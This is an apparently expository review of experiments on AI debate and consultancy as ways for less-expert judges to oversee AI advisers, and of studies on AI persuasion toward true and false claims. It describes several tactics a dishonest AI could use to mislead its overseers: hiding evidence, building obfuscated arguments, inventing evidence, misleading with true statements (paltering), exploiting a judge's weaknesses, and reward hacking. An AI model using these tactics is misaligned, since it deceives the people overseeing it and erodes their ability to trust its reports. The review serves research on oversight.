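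Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar advantage with AI advisers. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on the quality of their explanations and how often they agreed with one another. They did not use the answer key to choose judges, because overseers of a superhuman AI would not have one. The main test used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser and collected 953 judgments on 47 questions.

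Each debate or consultancy ran for three rounds. The single adviser in a consultancy could write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. AI judges scored lower, with 76% in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% with no adviser.

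Some human judges questioned the advisers between rounds, while others only read a finished transcript. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (*p* = 0.048 with questions and 0.001 without). Judges who read finished debates were as accurate as those who asked questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is unclear.

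The judges' confidence was also more useful than in the earlier experiment. In the finished debates, judges were at least 75% sure of their answer about two-thirds of the time, and 94% of those answers were right. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%. An organisation could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges, provided confidence remains a good guide on harder questions.

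### Making advisers more persuasive

Training an AI on people's ratings pushes it to sound convincing. Khan and colleagues imitated this pressure without retraining their models. In each round, the adviser wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, or 16 in the main test with human judges. Another AI model, which could not see the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and the version with the highest estimate went into the transcript. In some cases, a model instead criticised the adviser's draft, and the adviser revised it.

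They rated 20 versions of four AI models in a tournament, using the Elo system from chess. If one adviser's rating is higher than another's by *d* points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 200-point lead in rating means winning about 76% of debates. Each adviser defended both right and wrong answers, so a high rating reflected general persuasiveness. AI models judged the tournament.

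In debates, more persuasive advisers made these AI judges more accurate. All the advisers did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the AI judge less accurate. Selecting the most convincing draft helped an adviser with a wrong answer more than one with a right answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for true claims, leaving more room to improve at defending false ones. Debate has the same problem, but the honest adviser's arguments also improve, and it can use them to expose the other side's false claims.

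The evidence that this holds for human judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues collected 519 further judgments using two advisers with lower ratings, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human judges were less accurate in debates between these advisers than in debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The lower-rated advisers were also less persuasive in consultancy. These results fit the pattern found with AI judges, but the researchers changed the model as well as its persuasiveness, so the difference may have arisen because GPT-4 Turbo understood the stories better and found better quotes.

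The ratings were also a poor guide to human judges' accuracy. Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points higher than GPT-3.5, yet human judges were almost equally accurate with both. Michael and colleagues saw a similar trend. With skilled human advisers instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. Greater persuasiveness may therefore help human judges in debate and harm them in consultancy, but no experiment here varied persuasiveness alone with human judges. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also much weaker optimization than using reinforcement learning to train a model to win.

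### How judges went wrong

Both teams read the cases that human judges got wrong and recorded the causes. The table shows the share of these errors that each cause contributed to. An error could have several causes.

| Cause of the error | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | – | 74% | – |
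| Honest adviser used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Honest adviser did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |

Michael's judges made only about 25 mistakes in each format, so small differences in their columns mean little. But the main difference between consultancy and debate appears in both experiments. In consultancy, judges mostly failed because the adviser hid the evidence they needed. In debate, one adviser had access to that evidence and wanted the judge to see it, but often overlooked it or used it badly.

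A dishonest adviser can hide evidence without telling an obvious lie. If a judge asks whether the story says what the ship's masters want, the adviser could give a real quote about the trap and leave out the promise to question and examine the passengers. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study found that a dishonest adviser could also simply deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. When judging, they learned to ask for longer quotes from particular parts of the story, which gave the adviser less control over what they saw. But Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who receives no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

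Better rules could prevent some of the mistakes judges made in debates. In a quarter of the wrong judgments that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either adviser could expose a false claim. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both cases. An extra round would not help judges who overlooked a clear argument or who trusted a false intuition over what the advisers showed them.

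Michael and colleagues see the errors as a reason for optimism about debate. They expect more capable honest advisers to find the evidence that those in the study missed, whereas more capable dishonest consultants should get better at hiding it. But the dishonest side of a debate would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be a deceptive strategy their participants never discovered. Transcripts of ordinary debates would not reveal such a strategy, because someone would have to invent it and test it against an honest opponent.

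### Why the results differ

The negative and positive results seem to conflict, but the experiments did not make the same comparison.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Rounds | Could the judge ask questions? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story for 90 seconds | 1 | No | Quotes without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story for up to 5 minutes per judgment | 2 | No | Quotes without arguments |
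| Michael and colleagues | Quotes only | Judge decided, 2.7 on average | Yes | One adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes only | 3 | In some conditions | One adviser |

Parrish's team asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotes from both sides, while the later teams asked whether a judge does better with two opposing advisers than with one. All four results would be consistent if much of the benefit of a second adviser came from the quotes it supplies. Judges in Parrish's comparison group already had those quotes, so the arguments would help them little.

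Michael and colleagues offer other explanations. Judges who can open the story may skim it and pay little attention to the arguments, whereas their judges had to rely on the advisers. Their debates also had no fixed end, so advisers always had to expect another challenge, which may have discouraged lying. Their judges could also ask for clarification.

Access to the story probably matters. The judges in the one-turn experiment scored about 68% on many of the questions before seeing any quotes, which left less room for improvement than the 60% that judges scored without advisers in Khan's test. Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and allowing five minutes per judgment in the two-turn experiment did not produce a benefit.

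The judge's questions do not seem essential, because Khan's judges did equally well without asking any. Debates also do not need to be open-ended, since Khan's always stopped after three rounds. The evidence on the number of rounds comes mostly from AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges gained nothing from more than two rounds, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. More rounds may help human judges, especially if they tend to miss an argument the first time.

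The quality of the advisers could explain why debate between copies of GPT-4 beat consultancy in Khan's experiments but not in Michael's. Selecting the most persuasive drafts probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because debate also beat consultancy in an early trial where Khan and colleagues did not select among drafts. That trial used the long-context version of GPT-4, as Michael's team had. Differences in the judges and in the advisers' instructions may have contributed. Chance may have too, because Michael's 163 sessions with GPT-4 were too few to rule out a ten-percentage-point advantage for debate.

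### Checking quotes and understanding a subject

Judges who reason from certified quotes are partly checking the evidence themselves, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well people evaluate arguments without such quotes. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotes.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotes matter, using an AI judge. The judge was least accurate when advisers gave only arguments, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. It was more accurate with both arguments and quotes, and most accurate with quotes alone, so the arguments made it worse at using the evidence. Parrish's human judges also gained from quotes and not from arguments, although they could see the story. Neither Khan's team nor Michael's showed human judges the quotes without the arguments, so nobody knows how much the arguments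 contributed to the 84% and 88%.

Even if the arguments contributed little, the second adviser was useful because each side searched a long text for the lines most damaging to the other, which a judge with a few minutes could not have done. Each debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed only a small part of the story, and they take this as a sign that debate could work with bodies of knowledge too large for a judge to study. They also argue that hiding the text fairly imitates the situation with a very knowledgeable AI, because the judge must depend on the advisers.

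But quotes would help the grid company's engineers much less. Anyone can see why a promise to question and examine the passengers counts against bounty hunters, but the engineers would first have to trust one of the advisers to interpret a line of figures from the blackout simulation, even if software certified where the line came from and an opposing AI quoted other lines.

Both teams recognise this limit. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. They add that some expertise consists of patterns learned from many examples, which a short set of quotes may be unable to convey. Khan and colleagues write that without certified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. They expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics,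 and accept that advanced models may know things that no tool can easily verify. They also tried debates without a hidden text, with a weaker AI model as the judge, and found no benefit.

When the advisers' arguments are too complex to follow, Michael and colleagues hope judges will at least stay uncertain rather than become confident in a wrong answer. The judges in their study were overconfident when nearly certain, so this would take training. As a last resort, they suggest judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its case. A judge following this rule could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it. In a debate about the blackout, the engineers might then reach no verdict, because neither AI could offer a proof they understood.

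## Two opposing advisers when the judge lacks the expertise

Most questions people ask an AI system have no hidden text that software could check quotes against. The judge then has to choose between two sets of assertions and can test them only against general knowledge.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test of this kind with 507 people from Prolific. They wrote ten questions on each of ten topics, and each question offered a true statement and a false one. On nuclear fusion, for example, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy. The false one was that it had never generated plasma or sustained a fusion reaction.

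Each person judged only one question. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had achieved controlled fusion on Earth or that no one had. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After that, some read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Others chatted for three rounds with one copy, which defended an assigned statement. Everyone then gave a second answer. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

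One debate concerned American policy on supersonic airliners. The adviser defending the true statement said that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and it cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The opposing adviser replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. A judge who remembers hearing of Concorde can use that memory to help decide between them, but one who has never heard of it has only the advisers' confident, conflicting claims to go on.

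| What judges did between their two answers | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
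| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 → 71 |

The main result, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised judges' confidence more than debate did.

### How far debate beat consultancy

The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. It finished with 53 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from an even split about 18% of the time.

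Carro and colleagues compared each format with its own starting point and reported no test of debate against consultancy for human judges. Finding a significant gain in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The published counts for final accuracy are 53 of 92 against 39 of 80, and a difference this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (*p* ≈ 0.28). Debate looks better on how much judges changed (*p* ≈ 0.04), but that figure is not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the debate group's low starting point favours it.

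Including the judges who read a debate before a discussion raises the number of people who answered the question they had just read about from 92 to 324. Of these, 48% were right beforehand and 59% afterwards, which is well above chance (*p* ≈ 0.002). Debate therefore probably helps people with questions like these, by about ten percentage points. It is less certain that debate helps more than consultancy, because only 80 people took part in consultancy, and even the larger debate group does not differ significantly from them in final accuracy (*p* is just over 0.1).

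Judges corrected wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after debate, although the paper's title credits debate with helping people correct their judgments. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one after a debate and 41% after consultancy. The formats differed more among judges who started with the right answer, with 89% keeping it after a debate and 56% after consultancy. That gap is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.001), although nobody planned this comparison in advance. In the larger group of 324 debate readers, 84% of those who started with the right answer kept it, and 35% of those who started with a wrong one corrected it.

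Judges who heard one adviser changed their minds 43% of the time, compared with 25% for those who heard two. The one-adviser judges changed for the worse about as often as for the better, as would happen if they tended to follow whichever case they heard, since the adviser was wrong half the time. The second adviser seems mainly to have stopped judges from abandoning correct answers. For the grid company, an opposing AI might therefore stop a false warning from misleading engineers who rightly trust the new software, but it would do less to help engineers who wrongly trust the software accept a true warning.

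Other differences between the formats could explain part of this result. Judges got up to 600 words of argument in a debate but only up to 300 from the single adviser in consultancy, and only judges in consultancy could ask questions. Khan and colleagues had designed their consultancy to avoid such a difference in length.

Carro and colleagues took the true statements in their questions from sources such as NASA, but no subject expert checked them. One was the general claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, and whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Judges may have marked some answers "wrong" for defensible reasons.

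Judges' confidence was a modest guide to their accuracy. Those who read a debate alone or before discussing it with others were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Khan's judges were right 94% of the time at a similar level of confidence, but they had certified quotes. On questions like Carro's, an organisation that acted only on confident verdicts would still be wrong about one time in four.

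### Judges who begin with a false belief

An overseer may start with a mistaken view of the whole subject, so Carro and colleagues compared judges who had chosen the true general statement at the start with those who had chosen the false one. After a debate, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% in the first group and from 20% to 44% in the second, which had more room to improve. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own after correction. Judges who had chosen the false statement got most answers wrong in every format the researchers tried, never scoring above 48%.

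*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19 and climate change, two subjects on which many people hold strong views. The judges, who had either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, were given one AI adviser (consultancy) or two opposing ones (debate). Debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects, and judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better.

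On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman found that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. This does not directly contradict Carro's finding that people with false beliefs gained most, because Carro measured gains against the judges' own earlier answers. Compared with consultancy judges, Carro's debate judges finished 12 percentage points ahead if they had started with a true general belief and 10 points ahead if they had started with a false one.

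Part of the difference between the two groups' gains in Rahman's experiment may come from the single-adviser results used as the baseline. Judges with mainstream beliefs appear to have done worse than sceptics with one adviser and about as well with two, so they had more room to improve. The difference in gains was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that debate helped both groups somewhat and that nobody yet knows whether it helps one more.

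Human judges were right 70.1% of the time in Rahman and colleagues' debates, compared with 57.6% in Carro's main debate group. The higher figure does not mean they were better at evaluating arguments, because people had spent years hearing claims about masks and vaccines, and many could reach the right verdict from what they already believed.

### Panels of judges

An organisation can combine several people's verdicts. After 216 people had read debates, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read about the same question. They counted each group's majority answer as its decision. These decisions were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the highest score of any format with human judges.

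This adds less than the headline figure suggests. The groups reuse people whose individual answers already appear in the results above, and weighting by confidence changed the net score by only two groups out of 72. The effect of the vote itself is about what simple arithmetic predicts. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *q*, their majority is right with probability

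3*q*² − 2*q*³.

For *q* = 0.59, the average for people who had read a debate, the formula gives 63%. But voting can do harm when *q* is below one half, because the majority then does worse than the average member. For *q* = 0.444, the score of debate judges who began with a false general belief, the formula gives 42%. Carro's groups in which most members held a false general belief also scored 42% by simple majority. A larger panel of such people would do even worse, because a vote cancels out mistakes only if people make different ones. Engineers who trained together and use the same models of the grid may well make the same mistakes.

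Unlike voting, discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose again. On this evidence, an organisation using several judges would do better to collect their verdicts before they confer.

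The same study put AI judges on panels. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Seven AI judges built on different models and given different backgrounds improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed the question without having to agree. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges did not reliably improve accuracy. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds that a dishonest adviser could learn to exploit errors that judges share, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro's debaters argued for fixed statements and did not search for the claims most likely to fool a panel, so the experiment does not test that risk.

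### When the judge lacks a skill

The judges in Carro's and Rahman's studies lacked facts, which someone can supply in a sentence that an ordinary reader will understand. Missing skill is harder to supply, and experiments on it with human judges have run into difficulties.

Researchers at New York University, where Michael and colleagues had run their story debates, piloted debate with people who could not program. AI advisers argued about what a piece of code would do, and the non-programmers decided which adviser was right. The pilots did not show the clear benefit from debate that the team had found with stories.

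Suppose, for example, that a very small Python program adds up the numbers in `range(1, 10)`. One adviser says the answer is 45, because the range stops before 10. The other says it is 55, because the range includes 10. The judge can see the whole program and do both sums, but the dispute is about a rule of the language, and both advisers state their version with equal confidence. A programmer knows at once that the answer is 45. For a non-programmer, breaking the dispute into smaller steps only leads to more rules of the same kind, and longer programs combine dozens of them.

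Chess isolates the gap in skill better, because both sides see the whole board and a beginner can learn the rules in an hour. In 2023, users of the web forum LessWrong began playing a game called Deception Chess. A weaker player took advice from three much stronger ones, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose, so the player could not simply follow the majority.

Suppose one adviser recommends giving up a bishop because this forces checkmate six moves later, and another says that the opponent has a defence on the fourth move. The player can work through both sequences on the board and confirm that every move is legal, but cannot tell whether either adviser has left out a better move, because finding that move takes skill the player lacks. The volunteers played too few games to estimate how often an honest adviser would prevail. Chess would suit a larger experiment well, since a computer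 can determine afterwards which advice was good.

### An error that neither adviser can find

In these examples, the honest adviser knows what is wrong with the other side's argument but has trouble explaining it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more basic problem they had found in debates between people on hard questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater cannot locate, and the dishonest debater may not know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

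In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, the honest adviser could always say which half of the range had the wrong count. In the following debate, the honest adviser lacks that ability.

1. The question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. It is in fact the product of two different primes with about 300 digits each.
2. The dishonest adviser says that it is prime. If a number is not prime, at least one of its divisors (other than 1) is no larger than its square root. The adviser therefore cuts the range from 2 to the square root into 1,000 blocks and claims, block by block, that none contains a divisor.
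3. Of these 1,000 claims, 999 are true. The false one concerns the block that contains the smaller of the two primes.
4. The honest adviser knows that the conclusion is wrong, because the number fails a quick test that every prime passes. But the test gives no hint of where the divisors are, and finding one would take today's computers far too long with any published method.
5. The judge asks the honest adviser which claim is false. It can only guess, with one chance in 1,000 of being right. Suppose it picks block 412. The dishonest adviser cuts that block into 1,000 smaller ones and asks it to choose again. They eventually reach a single number, the judge tries the division, and it leaves a remainder.

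The judge has now watched the honest adviser challenge a claim and lose. Every step the judge checked was correct, but the conclusion is false. The honest adviser could still win this debate by teaching the judge the quick test. On many questions, though, it would have no such short proof, because it would have recognised the false conclusion from experience with a very large number of similar cases.

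The same could happen in a debate about the power grid. The AI defending the new software might divide its case into 100 claims, each about a separate component and each 99% likely to be true. An engineer who checks any one claim will almost certainly find nothing wrong. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opposing AI may be sure that a blackout is coming but unable to say which component will fail first.

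Engineers could distrust any long argument in which they cannot check every step. This would protect them from the obfuscated case for the software, but it would also make them reject a sound warning of a blackout, which may depend on just as many steps. Asking the two advisers to find the weak point does not help when neither knows where it is. The errors in the story debates were different, because the decisive passage existed and a better adviser could have found it. More capable advisers might find some weak points sooner, but the dishonest one could also build longer arguments.

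Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate to reduce the problem. One AI divides a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, which lets it express doubt without naming the faulty step. Carro and colleagues class this proposal as theoretical work on debate rather than an experiment with judges.

### AI models as substitute judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence on debate without hidden texts comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. Both groups read debates from the same collection, so the study directly tests whether AI judges can substitute for human ones.

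When the AI judges had no special instructions, the effect of debate on their accuracy varied so much that a study using only one of them could have concluded either that debate works or that it is harmful. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant, and fell slightly more in consultancy. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72% to 48%.

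AI judges are poor substitutes for people partly because they already know many of the answers. The commercial models were right about 85% of the time or more before a debate, compared with about 49% for people, presumably because the facts were in the models' training data. To imitate an ignorant or mistaken judge, Carro and colleagues told the models which general belief to hold. Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false belief, was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards, while people who really held that belief went from 20% to 44%. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they accept that it may have been weighing one instruction against another rather than revising a belief.

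People became more confident after a debate, and their most confident answers were the most reliable, whereas Claude's confidence fell even in groups whose accuracy improved. When Claude was instructed to hold a false belief, it was less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so an organisation that kept only its most confident verdicts would have kept the least accurate ones. The small open models were also sensitive to which argument came first, an effect that did not appear in Claude.

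AI judges can match people's average accuracy and still make rather different mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, AI judges without a persona scored 69.8% and human judges scored 70.1%. AI judges with personas that imitated human participants scored 78.5%, which the researchers regard as a promising sign for AI supervision. But AI and human judges agreed on only about two-thirds of the COVID-19 claims. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% if their errors were independent. These differences matter most to anyone studying whether a false argument would fool a person.

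Earlier research with AI judges also found mixed results. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when the advisers had no text hidden from the judge, debate did little better than letting the AI judge answer the question directly. It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the advisers or was the same model. They suggested this may be because developers train models to answer questions, which could make judging a debate an unfamiliar task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied code and logic and found that debate helps an AI judge only if the advisers are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

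Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap between judge and advisers is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow its arguments. The human results do not fit this pattern well, because people presumably had the largest gap and still improved. The researchers call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and people differ from AI models in more than capability.

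AI judges are still useful for training AIs through debate. This takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so a model will often do the judging. Carro and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2026. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Because that judge was an AI, the experiment can't show which weaknesses debaters would find if they practised on people.

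## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

If people found true claims more convincing than false ones, they would have some protection against being misled, even when they heard from only one adviser and couldn't check what it said. Researchers can test this by having the same AI system argue for a true claim to some people and a false claim to others, with equal skill and effort. Truth has an advantage if people's beliefs shift more toward the claim when it is true.

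Many persuasion experiments cannot show whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because they measure only how far opinions move. If an AI persuades people that the government should cut a tax, researchers have no known correct answer to check that opinion against. A proper test needs questions with known answers and a baseline for what people would have believed without the AI.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

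In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again.

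An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth. The instructions for the two sides differed only in which conclusion to defend. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory with made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

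The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the fourth used newer models from several companies. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| AI model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
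| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Neither version of GPT-4o showed a significant difference between arguing for the theories and arguing against them. Among the newer models, Gemini changed people's beliefs more when it argued against the theories, while Claude and Grok changed them more when they argued in favour. Costello and colleagues concluded that truth had no consistent advantage in average belief change.

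Gemini raised belief in the theories by 16 points, even though the fact-check classed 89% of the claims it made in support of them as false. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they learned more new information from them. But when all four experiments were combined, participants rated the AI that argued against the theories slightly higher, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings from the first two.

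### Large changes, corrections and sharing

Arguing for the truth produced more large changes in belief in the first experiment. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The average changes were similar because the case for the theories produced more small ones. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely.

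The starting points could explain part of this difference. Participants began at 55 on average, so they had more room to move down than up. For example, someone who starts at 70 can drop 40 points but cannot gain 40.

False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information. A second AI then rebutted each false claim from the conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The standard version of GPT-4o gave a similar result.

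This shows that people will give up a false belief minutes after acquiring it if someone tells them who misled them and about what. The second AI had the first one's instructions, which showed which side was allowed to lie. The overseers of the grid company's AI would have no source with that information. They would hear a warning and perhaps a rebuttal, without knowing which to believe.

Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would probably post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, each increased supportive posts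 by only about 9 points, and neither increase was quite significant.

Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share because spreading false claims can damage their reputation. An overseer's decision is also public, so overseers may be more cautious about acting on a claim than about privately believing it. But this caution probably depends on what sounds respectable as well as on what is true. An overseer might be embarrassed to endorse a correct warning that every other engineer considers absurd, just as people are embarrassed to endorse conspiracy theories.

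### Limiting the AI to accurate statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. The case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without the restriction. The share of false claims in the AI's arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%.

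Part of the drop came from the AI failing to argue its assigned side. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the restriction.

An AI can make a false theory more believable using mostly true statements. For example, it could truthfully say that governments have sprayed chemicals from aircraft to make rain, without mentioning that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. Psychologists call this paltering. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate, so a fact-checker checking them one at a time would often have found nothing wrong.

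The restriction favoured true theories by leaving the AI with less to say in support of false ones. It did not make people better at recognising false claims, and it protects them only if the AI obeys it. It also would not prevent honest mistakes, because an AI could obey it and still give a wrong blackout forecast that it had judged accurate.

Developers can build a similar restriction into a model. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theories in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the others it argued against them, and average belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok had no comparable safeguard and followed the instruction in 88–97% of conversations.

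### A quiz with known answers

Belief ratings show how much people changed their minds but not whether they would have picked the right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this directly by giving 888 people a ten-question quiz. The questions included trivia and forecasts of future events, and each had two possible answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with an adviser, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The adviser argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

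Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human advisers earned money for persuading them. The researchers told quiz takers that their adviser might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. The table shows the share of questions quiz takers answered correctly. The last column is the average of the two conditions, which is what quiz takers would score if the adviser were truthful half the time.

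| Adviser | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude's truthful arguments raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15. Without an adviser, people chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time. With Claude's advice, they accepted 82% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. This gap doesn't show that they could spot lies, because they already favored the right answer without advice.

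These percentages could understate the effect of truthful arguments, because people had less room to improve than to get worse. Recchia and colleagues used log-odds, which allow for this. On that scale, average accuracy rose by 0.69 with truthful arguments and fell by almost the same amount, 0.65, with deceptive ones. Quiz takers with an adviser who lied half the time were no more accurate than people who had no adviser. They resisted many of the lies, but apparently because of what they already knew.

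A follow-up with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% without an adviser, 83.6% with truthful arguments and 57.8% with deceptive ones. In log-odds, deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 0.80 and truthful ones raised it by 0.51, so the deceptive arguments were, if anything, more persuasive.

However, quiz takers grew warier of the AI's lies as the quiz went on. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, a drop of about 14 points between the first question and the last. Their likelihood of following it to a right answer did not fall detectably. DeepSeek's results were similar, but human advisers' success did not change in either direction.

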